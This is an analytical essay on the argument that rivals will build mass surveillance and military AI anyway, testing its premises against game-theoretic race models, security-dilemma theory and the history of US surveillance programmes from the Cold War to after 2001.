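# The claim that rivals will proceed anyway, as a justification for mass surveillance and military AI

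## What is the claim that holding back forfeits security?

Governments and companies that want to watch large populations, or to put artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons quickly, often argue that a rival will do it anyway, so a country that holds back only makes itself weaker. We call this the race argument.

A Pentagon official recently made this claim during a contract dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. On 26 February 2026 CBS News asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, why the military would not promise in writing not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for final targeting decisions made without a human. Michael replied that law and Pentagon policy already bar those uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing." CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* reports that he added that the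 country also had to "be prepared for what China is doing", and so the Pentagon would never say in writing to a company that it could not defend itself.

Other proponents have put the case more fully than Michael, who was answering a reporter during a dispute. DW reported that in April 2026 Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the American military, used its official X account to post 22 points from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp. According to the fifth point of *The Technological Republic, in brief*, AI weapons are certain to arrive, and the only open question is "who will build them and for what purpose". It adds that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about the merits of such technology and "will proceed". Fortune (2026) took the passage to be aimed at technology workers who resist military contracts.

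Courtney Manning, who runs an AI programme at the American Security Project, a think tank, lays out the reasoning behind those lines more clearly in *AI Arms Race 01* (2025). Manning argues that if China surpassed America in computing power, energy supply, AI and weapons, Beijing could overcome American and allied defences and tilt the world towards authoritarian rule. Chinese officials answer to no voters, and Chinese firms, in Manning's account, lag far behind American ones on safety. If America hesitated, the dangerous version of the technology would therefore still arrive, and the lead would pass to "those who do not believe in restraint". Manning nevertheless accepts some regulation of industry.

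This argument is moral as well as strategic, which is its real strength. If one country's restraint leaves about the same amount of a capability in the world and changes only who has the best of it, then people who care about civil liberties and careful targeting have the most reason to want the scrupulous side ahead. Anthropic's position is closer to this argument than the dispute suggests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CBS interview transcribed by Cockatoo that the company accepted "98% or 99%" of the military's intended uses and objected to two.

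### The four premises

Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rival is in fact building or using the capability (the rival premise).
2. The rival would do so whatever one's own side does (the independence premise).
3. Having or lacking the capability makes a large difference to security (the advantage premise).
4. Adopting the capability does less harm than falling behind (the cost premise).

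The first three lead to the conclusion that holding back forfeits security. The fourth is needed to turn that conclusion into a reason to go ahead, because a country can lose something by abstaining and still be right to abstain.

Officials rarely state all four premises. "They will proceed" combines the first two. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes American politicians on the other two in order to argue against them. Senator Chuck Schumer states the premise about advantage: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth states the premise about risk, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

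The rival premise is the easiest to test, in principle, because budgets, procurement notices and battlefield wreckage can all show what a rival has built. The test has to be about a particular capability, because "AI" is too broad. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Even if they are right, China could be hurrying ahead with armed drones. A mistake here has serious consequences because, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out, the motive for an American superintelligence project depends on the assumption that adversaries are racing towards it too. Much of the evidence is also secret, and the people who hold it are not neutral. Barack Obama conceded an "inevitable bias" towards collecting more information among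 everyone responsible for national security, himself included, in a speech that the White House published as *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs* (2014).

Nobody can observe directly whether the independence premise holds, because it concerns what rivals would do if one's own side behaved differently. The usable evidence is indirect: what rivals did when the other side stopped or slowed, when their programmes began, and the reasons recorded in their internal papers. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can help to produce one through what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Where that is happening, the independence premise does not fully hold, because the rival is proceeding partly in response to its opponent.

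The evidence for the advantage premise is results, such as attacks prevented and battles won, and how long a lead lasts. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson take this as a sign that AI leads are short, but they also note that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. Schumer's "everywhere" is far too general to test, unlike a claim about one technology and one kind of conflict.

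The cost premise is the most awkward of the four because it requires comparing harms that leave records, such as wrongful killings, misused files and accidents, with the harm of falling behind, which is mostly a forecast. Some versions of the argument avoid the comparison. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that states should minimise any rule that might slow their own developers because outrunning the adversary is the decisive objective. Anyone who holds this view values the advantage so highly that no harm could outweigh it, and is no longer arguing for the cost premise.

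### What the terms cover

*Mass surveillance* means collecting or analysing data on large numbers of people whom nobody individually suspects of anything. Suppose a phone app logs where its users go, the firm behind it sells the logs, and a government agency buys them for a whole city and has an AI system work out who visits whom. Amodei gave CBS a general version of this example and said that it "actually isn't illegal" but was useless before AI. Michael objects that Anthropic itself buys databases and scrapes the internet "at mass scale", as he told Pirate Wires (2026), so the Pentagon should be able to do the same. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he describes the disputed practice as an effort to "bulk-collect public information on people". He has a point about consistency, but the practice is still mass surveillance when the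 records are bought or public, because the definition depends on whose data it is and whether anyone suspects them.

*Bulk collection* is a method of mass surveillance in which an agency gathers whole sets of communications or records first and searches them afterwards. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, did this with American telephone records. It collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, including routine ones, but not what was said. According to Obama, analysts could query the database only when they had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to a terrorist organisation.

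An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines it in almost the same way and includes weapons that a human supervises and could override. The definition depends on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. It is only American policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

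Michael's favourite example is a laser that shoots down drones over a base while the soldiers sleep. The same definition also covers Russia's V2U, a very different weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as a munition that circles over an area and can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. A good argument for the laser therefore doesn't by itself justify the V2U.

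Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has already selected. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced in June 2026, distinguishes between selecting specific targets and selecting a type of target. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" and leave the rest to the weapon, but selecting a model of tank, wherever one appears, lets the weapon choose the target.

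*Restraint* means deciding not to build, deploy or use a capability that one could have, or deciding to limit it. In 2014, for example, Obama ordered an end to the phone-records programme "as it currently exists", so that the government would no longer hold the database. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) sets a limit instead, permitting the interception of communications only so far as it is "proportionate to the validated intelligence priority" that it serves. Restraint need not be a favour to the other side. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which deals with powerful AI and the risk of preventive war, recommends that the United States exercise restraint for its own benefit.

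### Three defences that sound like the race argument

Officials often defend a programme by saying that the threat is grave, that every state spies, or that the practice is lawful. These arguments are distinct from the race argument but tend to appear alongside it. Obama's 2014 speech includes all four in 43 minutes, and each can be used to defend the collection of phone records.

Obama defended the NSA's database of phone records as a response to the grave threat of terrorism. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA saw the call but could not see that it came from inside the United States, and the database was supposed to close that gap. Obama also said that few spy agencies, if any, constrain what they do beyond their own borders. For legal support, he could point to a supervising court and to Congress,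 which had repeatedly reauthorised the programme. He then made the race argument that "we cannot unilaterally disarm our intelligence agencies", because foreign services were constantly probing American networks and accelerating their own programmes.

One can separate these arguments by imagining that the rival gives up its programme. Al-Mihdhar's call would be just as alarming and the court's approval just as valid, but Obama's line about disarmament would no longer apply. The remark that everyone spies would also be weaker, but it is a reply to a charge of hypocrisy, not a claim about security, so a state could accept it in full and still lose nothing by stopping. Obama's line was about intelligence capabilities in general, where foreign services do compete. It did little to justify the phone records programme, because al-Qaeda had no such database for America to match.

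Michael's answer to CBS mixes the defences in the same way. If the law bars mass surveillance of Americans and the military means to obey it, a written promise barely restricts the Pentagon further. The remark about China matters only if the promise might one day forbid something the law allows. So Michael was defending an option more than a programme, and that requires less evidence because it is enough that a rival might do the same. SecurityWeek's paraphrase, in which the Pentagon seeks autonomous drone swarms to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same", has the same weakness. Michael also refused on the grounds that no private company should write the military's rules, a serious point about who decides that does not depend on China.

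### Weapons and surveillance at home

Michael gave different defences for surveillance and autonomy when he discussed them separately. Earlier in February, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* (2026), he defended the Pentagon on surveillance by citing Congress, regulation and the Pentagon's compliance with both. He defended autonomy with the example of a hypersonic missile launched from China, with 90 seconds to bring it down. In March he told Pirate Wires that mass surveillance is "not our business", and the magazine noted that he did not deny wanting autonomous weapons.

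The difference makes sense because a rival's missile can kill people in another country, while cameras that a rival points at its own citizens cannot. Watching one's own citizens in return would not disable those cameras. In the 2014 speech, Obama calls East Germany's surveillance of its people "a cautionary tale" and does not suggest that the United States ever had a gap to close with the East German secret police.

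A rival's domestic surveillance could still matter indirectly. Manning writes that data from users of WeChat and DeepSeek feeds China's surveillance algorithms, and Pirate Wires reports that the Pentagon uses commercially obtained data to tune its AI and build better intelligence profiles. If data about ordinary people improves military AI, a state that declines to gather it is at a disadvantage. That claim depends on more steps than the one about the missile, and each step needs its own evidence. Foreign spying on Americans is a direct threat, but the first defense is to protect information, which can be done without collecting data on anyone. Obama mentioned, for example, that the White House keeps iPhones out of the Situation Room.

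The missile scenario is an argument from a grave threat rather than from a rival's use of AI. Even if China had no AI, the missile would still arrive in 90 seconds, too fast for a human operator, and that speed would call for an automatic defence. Building drone swarms to match Chinese drone swarms is a proper case of the race argument.

By contrast, the independence premise, that a rival will proceed regardless, is safest for domestic surveillance, which has the least bearing on anyone else's security. A government that watches its own people to stay in power will presumably go on doing so whether or not Washington keeps phone records. The premise is most doubtful for weapons, which affect others' security the most and so give each side cause to react to the other. Rendall and colleagues warn that the mere possibility of world dominance through superintelligence could set off "an intense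 security dilemma and arms race".

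## When does the reasoning hold in theory?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us check the race argument with a simple numerical example. Suppose two states must each decide whether to proceed with a capability or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented scores for how well a state does in each outcome.

| | Both hold back | Proceed alone | Both proceed | Hold back alone |
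|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Standalone measure | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

### Three sets of payoffs

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3q on average, and proceeding is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. Proceeding is therefore better by 1 whatever the value of q. Both states can work this out, so both proceed and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

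With these payoffs, a state gains the same 1 by going ahead whether its rival proceeds or holds back. The payoffs therefore support going ahead, but the reason officials usually give, "They will do it anyway", adds nothing to the case.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q and proceeding is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2, so holding back is better when q is above 2/3. Holding back is worth 3.6 against 2.9 for proceeding when q is 90%, but only 2 against 2.5 when q is 50%. The race argument works here as its proponents state it, because the better choice depends on what each side believes about the other. A wrong belief also does the most damage here, since both sides like mutual restraint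 best but can still abandon it out of fear of each other. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a hunter who merely voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to leave.

The standalone measure has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3, and neither depends on the rival. Proceeding loses 1 whatever q is. If the cost were 1, proceeding would gain 1, again whatever q is. The rival's conduct is no reason either way. (q drops out of the prisoner's dilemma too, but there each side's decision to proceed costs the other 3, so the two have something to bargain over.)

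Each of the race argument's four premises corresponds to part of this example. The rival premise is that q is low, and the independence premise is that q stays the same whatever one's own side does. The advantage premise concerns how much worse it is to hold back alone than to proceed along with the rival. The cost premise concerns harms that the scores for proceeding may have left out. Suppose a weapon in the prisoner's dilemma also does 2 points of harm to the side that fields it, through accidents or abuse. Proceeding is then worth 3q − 1 and holding back is worth 3q, so holding back is better by 1 point at every q.

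Sometimes an argument leaves an outcome out of the table. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers the cases where Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone and both build, and concludes in favour of building. It never mentions the possibility that neither would build. The claim that adversaries "will proceed" excludes the same possibility by setting q at zero.

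The payoffs from surveilling one's own citizens depend little on what rivals do. Surveillance may catch criminals or chill dissent, but it does so to the same extent whether or not Beijing watches its own population. The exception is that surveillance data could help train military AI, and anyone who relies on that argument has to show how much the data adds.

Spying on foreign militaries is harder to classify. It is again mostly a standalone measure, though usually one worth having, because knowing where a rival keeps its missiles is useful even if the rival has no spies. An intrusion that could also prepare an attack threatens the other side and moves the payoffs towards the prisoner's dilemma. But mutual spying can also leave both sides better off than mutual ignorance, because each can learn that the other is not preparing to strike.

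Autonomous weapons could fit either the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, and much of the policy dispute is about which one they fit. If being the only side to field them makes wars easy to win, a state will want them whatever its rival does. If they mostly cause accidents, speed up escalation and spread to smaller powers, both sides may prefer a world without them and build them only out of fear. Military budgets don't reveal which preference a state has, because a state that is afraid buys the same drones as one that wants an advantage. A laser that protects soldiers from drones while they sleep fits neither game well, because its value depends on whether the rival has drones to send, not on whether the rival has lasers.

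### The security dilemma

Fear can produce an arms race even between states that want only to keep what they have. This is the security dilemma, which Jervis contrasts with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough for that could also seize German trade and colonies.

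In Jervis's account, the harm a state suffers by holding back alone does the most to drive the dilemma. In the stag hunt above, that outcome scores 0. If it scored 1, restraint would become the better choice once q passed 1/2 instead of 2/3. If it scored 2, restraint would be better at any q above zero. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and respond afterwards. Before they built the hydrogen bomb, Americans argued over whether their country could safely wait. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, whereas advocates thought that if the Soviets got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". This disagreement could have persisted even if both sides had agreed on every fact about the Soviet programme.

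Jervis then asks two questions about weapons. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets each dollar of attacking forces. If one side adds $100 million, the other can restore its safety with $50 million, the first may answer with $25 million, and each increase is smaller than the last. If it takes $2 to offset $1, the increases keep growing, from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million. When attack has the advantage, there is also more to gain from striking first, which makes a crisis more dangerous.

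The other question is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A line of forts with fixed guns protects a state but cannot be used to invade another. Where states can protect themselves with such arms, those that want only to be left alone can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning by buying offensive ones. Jervis thinks this comes close to abolishing the dilemma. His example is nuclear missiles on submarines, which are poor weapons for destroying other missile submarines. Each side can therefore decide how many it needs to deter an attack regardless of the size of the other's fleet, which makes the purchase a standalone measure in the sense used above.

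Combining the two questions gives four possible worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and offensive weapons are hard to tell apart from defensive ones. Jervis thinks Europe before the First World War resembled this world, because leaders believed that attack would win. Trench warfare soon proved them wrong, but they had already acted on that belief. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapons are easy to tell apart.

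Autonomous weapons don't fit neatly into any of the four. A fixed laser is about as defensive as a weapon can be, while a munition that flies out to search for targets can serve an invader or a defender. A Spanish diplomat between the wars thought it hopeless to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, since a weapon is either "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis disagrees, although he concedes that context matters even for air defences. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops.

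### Two models with opposite advice

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model. In that model, both sides seek only security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, and the competition reinforces itself. The remedy is reassurance, which may mean limiting one's own weapons. The deterrence model assumes a rival that wants to expand and probes for weakness. Restraint encourages such a rival, so the remedy is visible strength.

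Restraint today makes the rival more likely to hold back later in the spiral model, and less likely to in the deterrence model. Under the independence premise it has neither effect, because the rival will arm whatever we do. This contradicts the claim, often made alongside it, that our strength will discourage the rival from arming. A hawk can consistently argue that the rival will build the weapon regardless and that we can deter only its use, but must then concede that going ahead will not slow the rival's programme.

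Each model is dangerous when applied to the wrong rival. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a failure of empathy, in which leaders assume that their peaceful aims are obvious and so treat the other side's alarm as proof of bad intent. The British made the reverse mistake in the 1930s. Many blamed the First World War on needless suspicion, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Charles Glaser (2011), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that analysts often overlook how a military policy changes the adversary's goals and its view of one's own resolve, and so recommend policies that reduce security. Before accepting that a rival "will proceed", one needs to know why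 it is proceeding, which a count of its weapons cannot show.

### Seeing what the rival does

So far each state has chosen once, without knowing the other's choice. Real rivals meet repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two states face those payoffs every year, and that d is the chance that the rivalry lasts another year. Each holds back until it sees the other proceed, and then proceeds every year after that. While both hold back, each gets 3 a year. A state that secretly proceeds gets 4 a year until its rival notices and 1 a year afterwards. If the rival notices after one year, a state does at least as well by holding back as long as d is at least 1/3. If cheating stays hidden for k years, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3, so slower detection makes restraint harder to sustain even though the payoffs are the same. If cheating would stay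 hidden for five years, for example, d must be at least about 0.8.

States can deliberately make the independence premise false. If a rival knows that its restraint will keep ours in place, what it does depends on what we do. Jervis adds that inspection gives warning of future dangers, and that states can split one large bargain into many small ones so that no single betrayal does much harm. Neither measure protects against a rival that later changes its mind. Repetition also stops helping if one secret success would end the contest, which is why people who expect superintelligence to give a decisive lead find little reassurance in repeated bargains.

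Software makes cheating hard to detect. An inspector can count drones on a runway, but a drone may look the same whether or not its software waits for an operator's approval, and an update can change the software overnight. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and they doubt whether states would accept the monitoring that limits on superintelligence would need. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical, so an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose economic and military secrets.

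States can also overestimate their rivals' progress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state can easily fake progress in AI and provoke others into chasing abilities that may be unachievable. Poor visibility therefore supports the race argument by making agreements harder to police, but it also makes it harder to establish the argument's premise that rivals will proceed anyway.

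Vaynman and Volpe propose a way to make control possible. Leading states and companies would form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would artificially create the kind of distinction that Jervis found in forts and submarines. But an inspector still couldn't use it to determine whether a plainly military weapon needs a human's approval to fire.

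### Racing when the danger is shared

The games above offer only two choices. In practice, a state that proceeds also decides how carefully to do so, and a race can affect that decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each of n teams has a capability, a number that chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting.
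2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

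Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. In the first case they consider, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. When there are two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

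If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, then with the same numbers its safety level becomes x/2, so stronger teams take more care. Averaged over possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader ahead by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because the laggard could overtake a more careful leader. The overall risk rises to 5/12, or about 42%.

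Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information about rivals could make everybody less safe. They also noted that whether private or public information is safer can change. Halving both enmity and µ in their formulas gives a risk of 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Extra competitors can matter more. With the original numbers, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability.

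Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the result further by adding luck. In their model of a race between two states, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. By their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 10. The earlier model, in which the highest score always wins, is the extreme case where decisiveness is infinite.

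When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners is less attractive because a small gain in speed adds little to the chance of winning. Public information is then safer than secrecy, since states that learn they are far apart compete less. In the high-enmity version that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, openness became more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness rose above 6. Complete ignorance was always at least as safe as each state knowing only its own capability. These results bear on a disagreement between Sarah Kreps, who thinks a faster and more transparent race to AI as capable as people could be more stable than years of ambiguity, and Miles Brundage, who thinks speed itself makes companies and countries careless. In the model, transparency makes the race safer only when small leads don't decide the outcome.

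Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with past races. For example, they attribute the American missile build-up after 1957 partly to a mistaken belief that the Soviets were far ahead. I put little weight on these examples as evidence, because there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy and, as they admit, decisiveness is difficult to measure. The mathematics is more useful because it helps show what someone who says rivals will proceed anyway has assumed.

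Two of their extensions matter for the moral form of the race argument, which holds that the scrupulous side must win because the other side is careless. First, they let some states mind a disaster more than others, and suggest that democracies will mind more. A democracy then takes less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because the autocracy's corner-cutting pushes it to cut corners too. The scrupulous side may still be the better winner, but it has lost some of the caution that made it better. Second, they let the loser's tests cause disasters, which seems closer to military AI, since both sides would field it. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. At full enmity, when neither side knows its capability, splitting responsibility equally can halve the care that each takes.

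Neither model gives competitors the option of staying out of the race, which the railway memorandum also omitted, so neither can be used to decide whether a state should race. Both also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. This assumption fits an escaped pathogen or an uncontrollable superintelligence better than a drone that kills the wrong family, where most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

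Other work does give the laggard a choice. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or has poor abilities, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that can enforce itself, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both results count against assuming that rivals will always proceed, because a laggard's choice can depend on how hostile and capable it is, and a leader can sometimes change that choice by offering something in return.

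### Glaser's test

Matching a rival's programme can therefore be a mistake even when the rival and the programme are real. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, replaces the question of whether arms races cause wars with the more practical question of whether a build-up is the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. On his account, a state whose situation requires arms should arm, even though this might provoke a war. If the build-up is "poorly matched to its security environment", the arming is suboptimal, and the race that follows leaves the state less secure. Restraint can also be the wrong choice by the same test.

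A state's environment includes its relative power and how easily it can defend itself. Power matters because a richer state is more likely to win a race, but Glaser, in an article for GW Research (2012), calls it "a grave mistake" to consider power alone. Distance makes a state harder to attack, especially across water, and nuclear weapons let it deter an adversary that is much wealthier and stronger.

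Leaders have to apply the test with the information they have, so they can reasonably decide on a build-up even when no rival is racing them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that borrows Glaser's term argues that American scientists were right to press for an atomic bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme, even though Germany had decided that June against a crash effort.

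For the United States and China, the result of the test depends on what America is trying to protect. With two oceans and a nuclear arsenal, America could probably still protect its own territory if China led in drone swarms. But the same lead could decide a war over Taiwan, because an ocean would lie between American forces and the fighting. Jervis describes a similar problem after the United States took the Philippines: it could not secure the islands without weakening Japan's defences, and Japan could not secure its own territory without weakening America's. An official who says that holding back from military AI would forfeit security should therefore specify whether that means the security of the homeland or of a distant commitment.

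## How has the claim been used to justify surveillance?

### The Cold War

In July 1954 President Eisenhower asked James Doolittle, an air force general, to lead a review of covert work by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency*, which Doolittle and three colleagues delivered that September, makes the race argument very bluntly. They wrote that the Soviet Union was an "implacable enemy" seeking world domination by any means, and that "there are no rules in such a game". They concluded that Americans had to reconsider their ideas of "fair play" and build a covert organisation that was, "if necessary, more ruthless than that employed by the enemy".

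The panel's argument contains all four premises. Moscow was already spying and subverting, it would not stop, and an America that kept to gentler methods might not survive. On the cost premise, the panel admitted that its philosophy was "fundamentally repugnant", but it did not weigh this against the benefit. It wrote that "no price is too high to pay" for early warning of an attack. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state who closed the American codebreaking office in 1929, had taken a very different view.

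The panel started from the rival premise rather than reaching it through its own research. Eisenhower's letter of instruction described international communism as "aggressively pressing its world-wide subversive program", and the panel then spent about two months hearing mainly from the CIA, other intelligence agencies and the officials who used their work. These people were unlikely to tell Doolittle that the danger was smaller than he thought, although the Soviet Union was in fact spying on a large scale.

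The panel wanted to watch foreigners abroad. It never suggested that America should control its own population as a police state does, and the only Americans it proposed to watch more closely were the CIA's own staff, who were to take repeated lie-detector tests. Soviet surveillance of Soviet citizens mattered to the panel only as an obstacle to spying. Fences, lights and constant identity checks had made it so hard to send in spies that the information they obtained was "negligible", so the panel proposed intercepting more communications and taking more photographs from the air.

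But American agencies were already watching Americans. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated them in 1975 and 1976, after press reports of abuses. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran twelve programmes between 1940 and 1973 in which they secretly and illegally opened letters inside the United States. In one, a CIA operation in New York that screened post to and from the Soviet Union, officers opened and photographed more than 215,000 items.

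Under another programme, SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of millions of private international telegrams between 1947 and 1975, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

Both programmes had a plausible connection to a rival, since a letter might expose a Soviet agent and a telegram might carry a foreign government's secrets. But the argument for them rested on the gravity of the threat, and would have been just as strong if the Soviet Union had never opened anyone's mail. The programmes also expanded beyond this justification, and by the late 1960s the NSA was searching international communications for the names of American protesters.

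COINTELPRO, which the FBI ran from 1956 to 1971, is much harder to connect with a foreign rival. Besides watching people, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, spread rumours and tried to get people sacked. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) identifies five groups of targets: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalist groups and the New Left. Only the Communist Party had close ties to Moscow. The committee also identified three purposes, which were protecting national security, preventing violence and maintaining the existing social and political order, the last of which does not require a foreign enemy.

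William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence work, told the committee that the FBI and Soviet agents had used such techniques against each other. He said the bureau "did not differentiate" when it then used them domestically, against any organisation it had targeted.

Presidents Johnson and Nixon wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War, so the CIA looked for links through Operation CHAOS. It indexed some 300,000 people and opened files on about 7,200 Americans, by the Church Committee's count. The reason given was a rival's conduct, but this was only a suspicion, and the CIA had to collect the data to find out whether it was true.

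Church and his colleagues accepted that hostile intelligence services were a danger, but objected to what officials had inferred from it. The Church Committee found that officials often never considered whether a programme was legal, and at other times deliberately ignored the law because they believed national security put them outside it. In a passage that Alpha History reproduces, the committee called some of the tactics "unworthy of a democracy and occasionally reminiscent of totalitarian regimes". In its 1975 report on assassination plots, it answered Doolittle almost directly: "The United States must not adopt the tactics of the enemy." It reasoned that each time the country uses wrong means, it loses some of the inner strength that makes it free. This is an objection to the cost premise, and it holds even if everything Doolittle wrote about Moscow was true.

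The historian John Earl Haynes gives the threat more weight. In *Venona* (1999), named after the American project that decrypted Soviet wartime cables, he and Harvey Klehr count 349 Americans and US residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. They describe the American Communist Party as a fifth column. They regard much of the government's early campaign against the party, including loyalty checks on federal employees, as a rational response to a real danger, but they think Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations were reckless.

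Haynes and Klehr's evidence lends some support even to SHAMROCK, because the Venona cables had travelled over commercial telegraph lines and wartime censors had made the companies hand over copies. The evidence is a good argument for reading Soviet diplomatic traffic and investigating the people who appear in it, but it does little to justify most of COINTELPRO. The espionage they document was at its height during the Second World War, so it is weak evidence that the FBI needed to harass students and civil-rights leaders in the 1960s.

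### After September 2001

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without warrants. When *The New York Times* revealed part of the programme in December 2005, Bush said it covered the international communications of "people with known links to al Qaeda". The NSA was also gathering telephone and internet records in bulk, and most of the people in those records had no such links.

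The justification for the programme was terrorism, not a race with a rival's spies. Congress gave part of it a legal basis in 2008 because many terrorists and other foreign targets had begun to use communications services based in the United States, as the House Intelligence Committee (2023) later explained. The new law let American agencies exploit an advantage they already had, so the reason for it was almost the opposite of a fear of falling behind.

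In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about these programmes. The Obama administration first defended the phone-records programme as a lawful tool against terrorism, and in August it published a detailed legal paper making that case.

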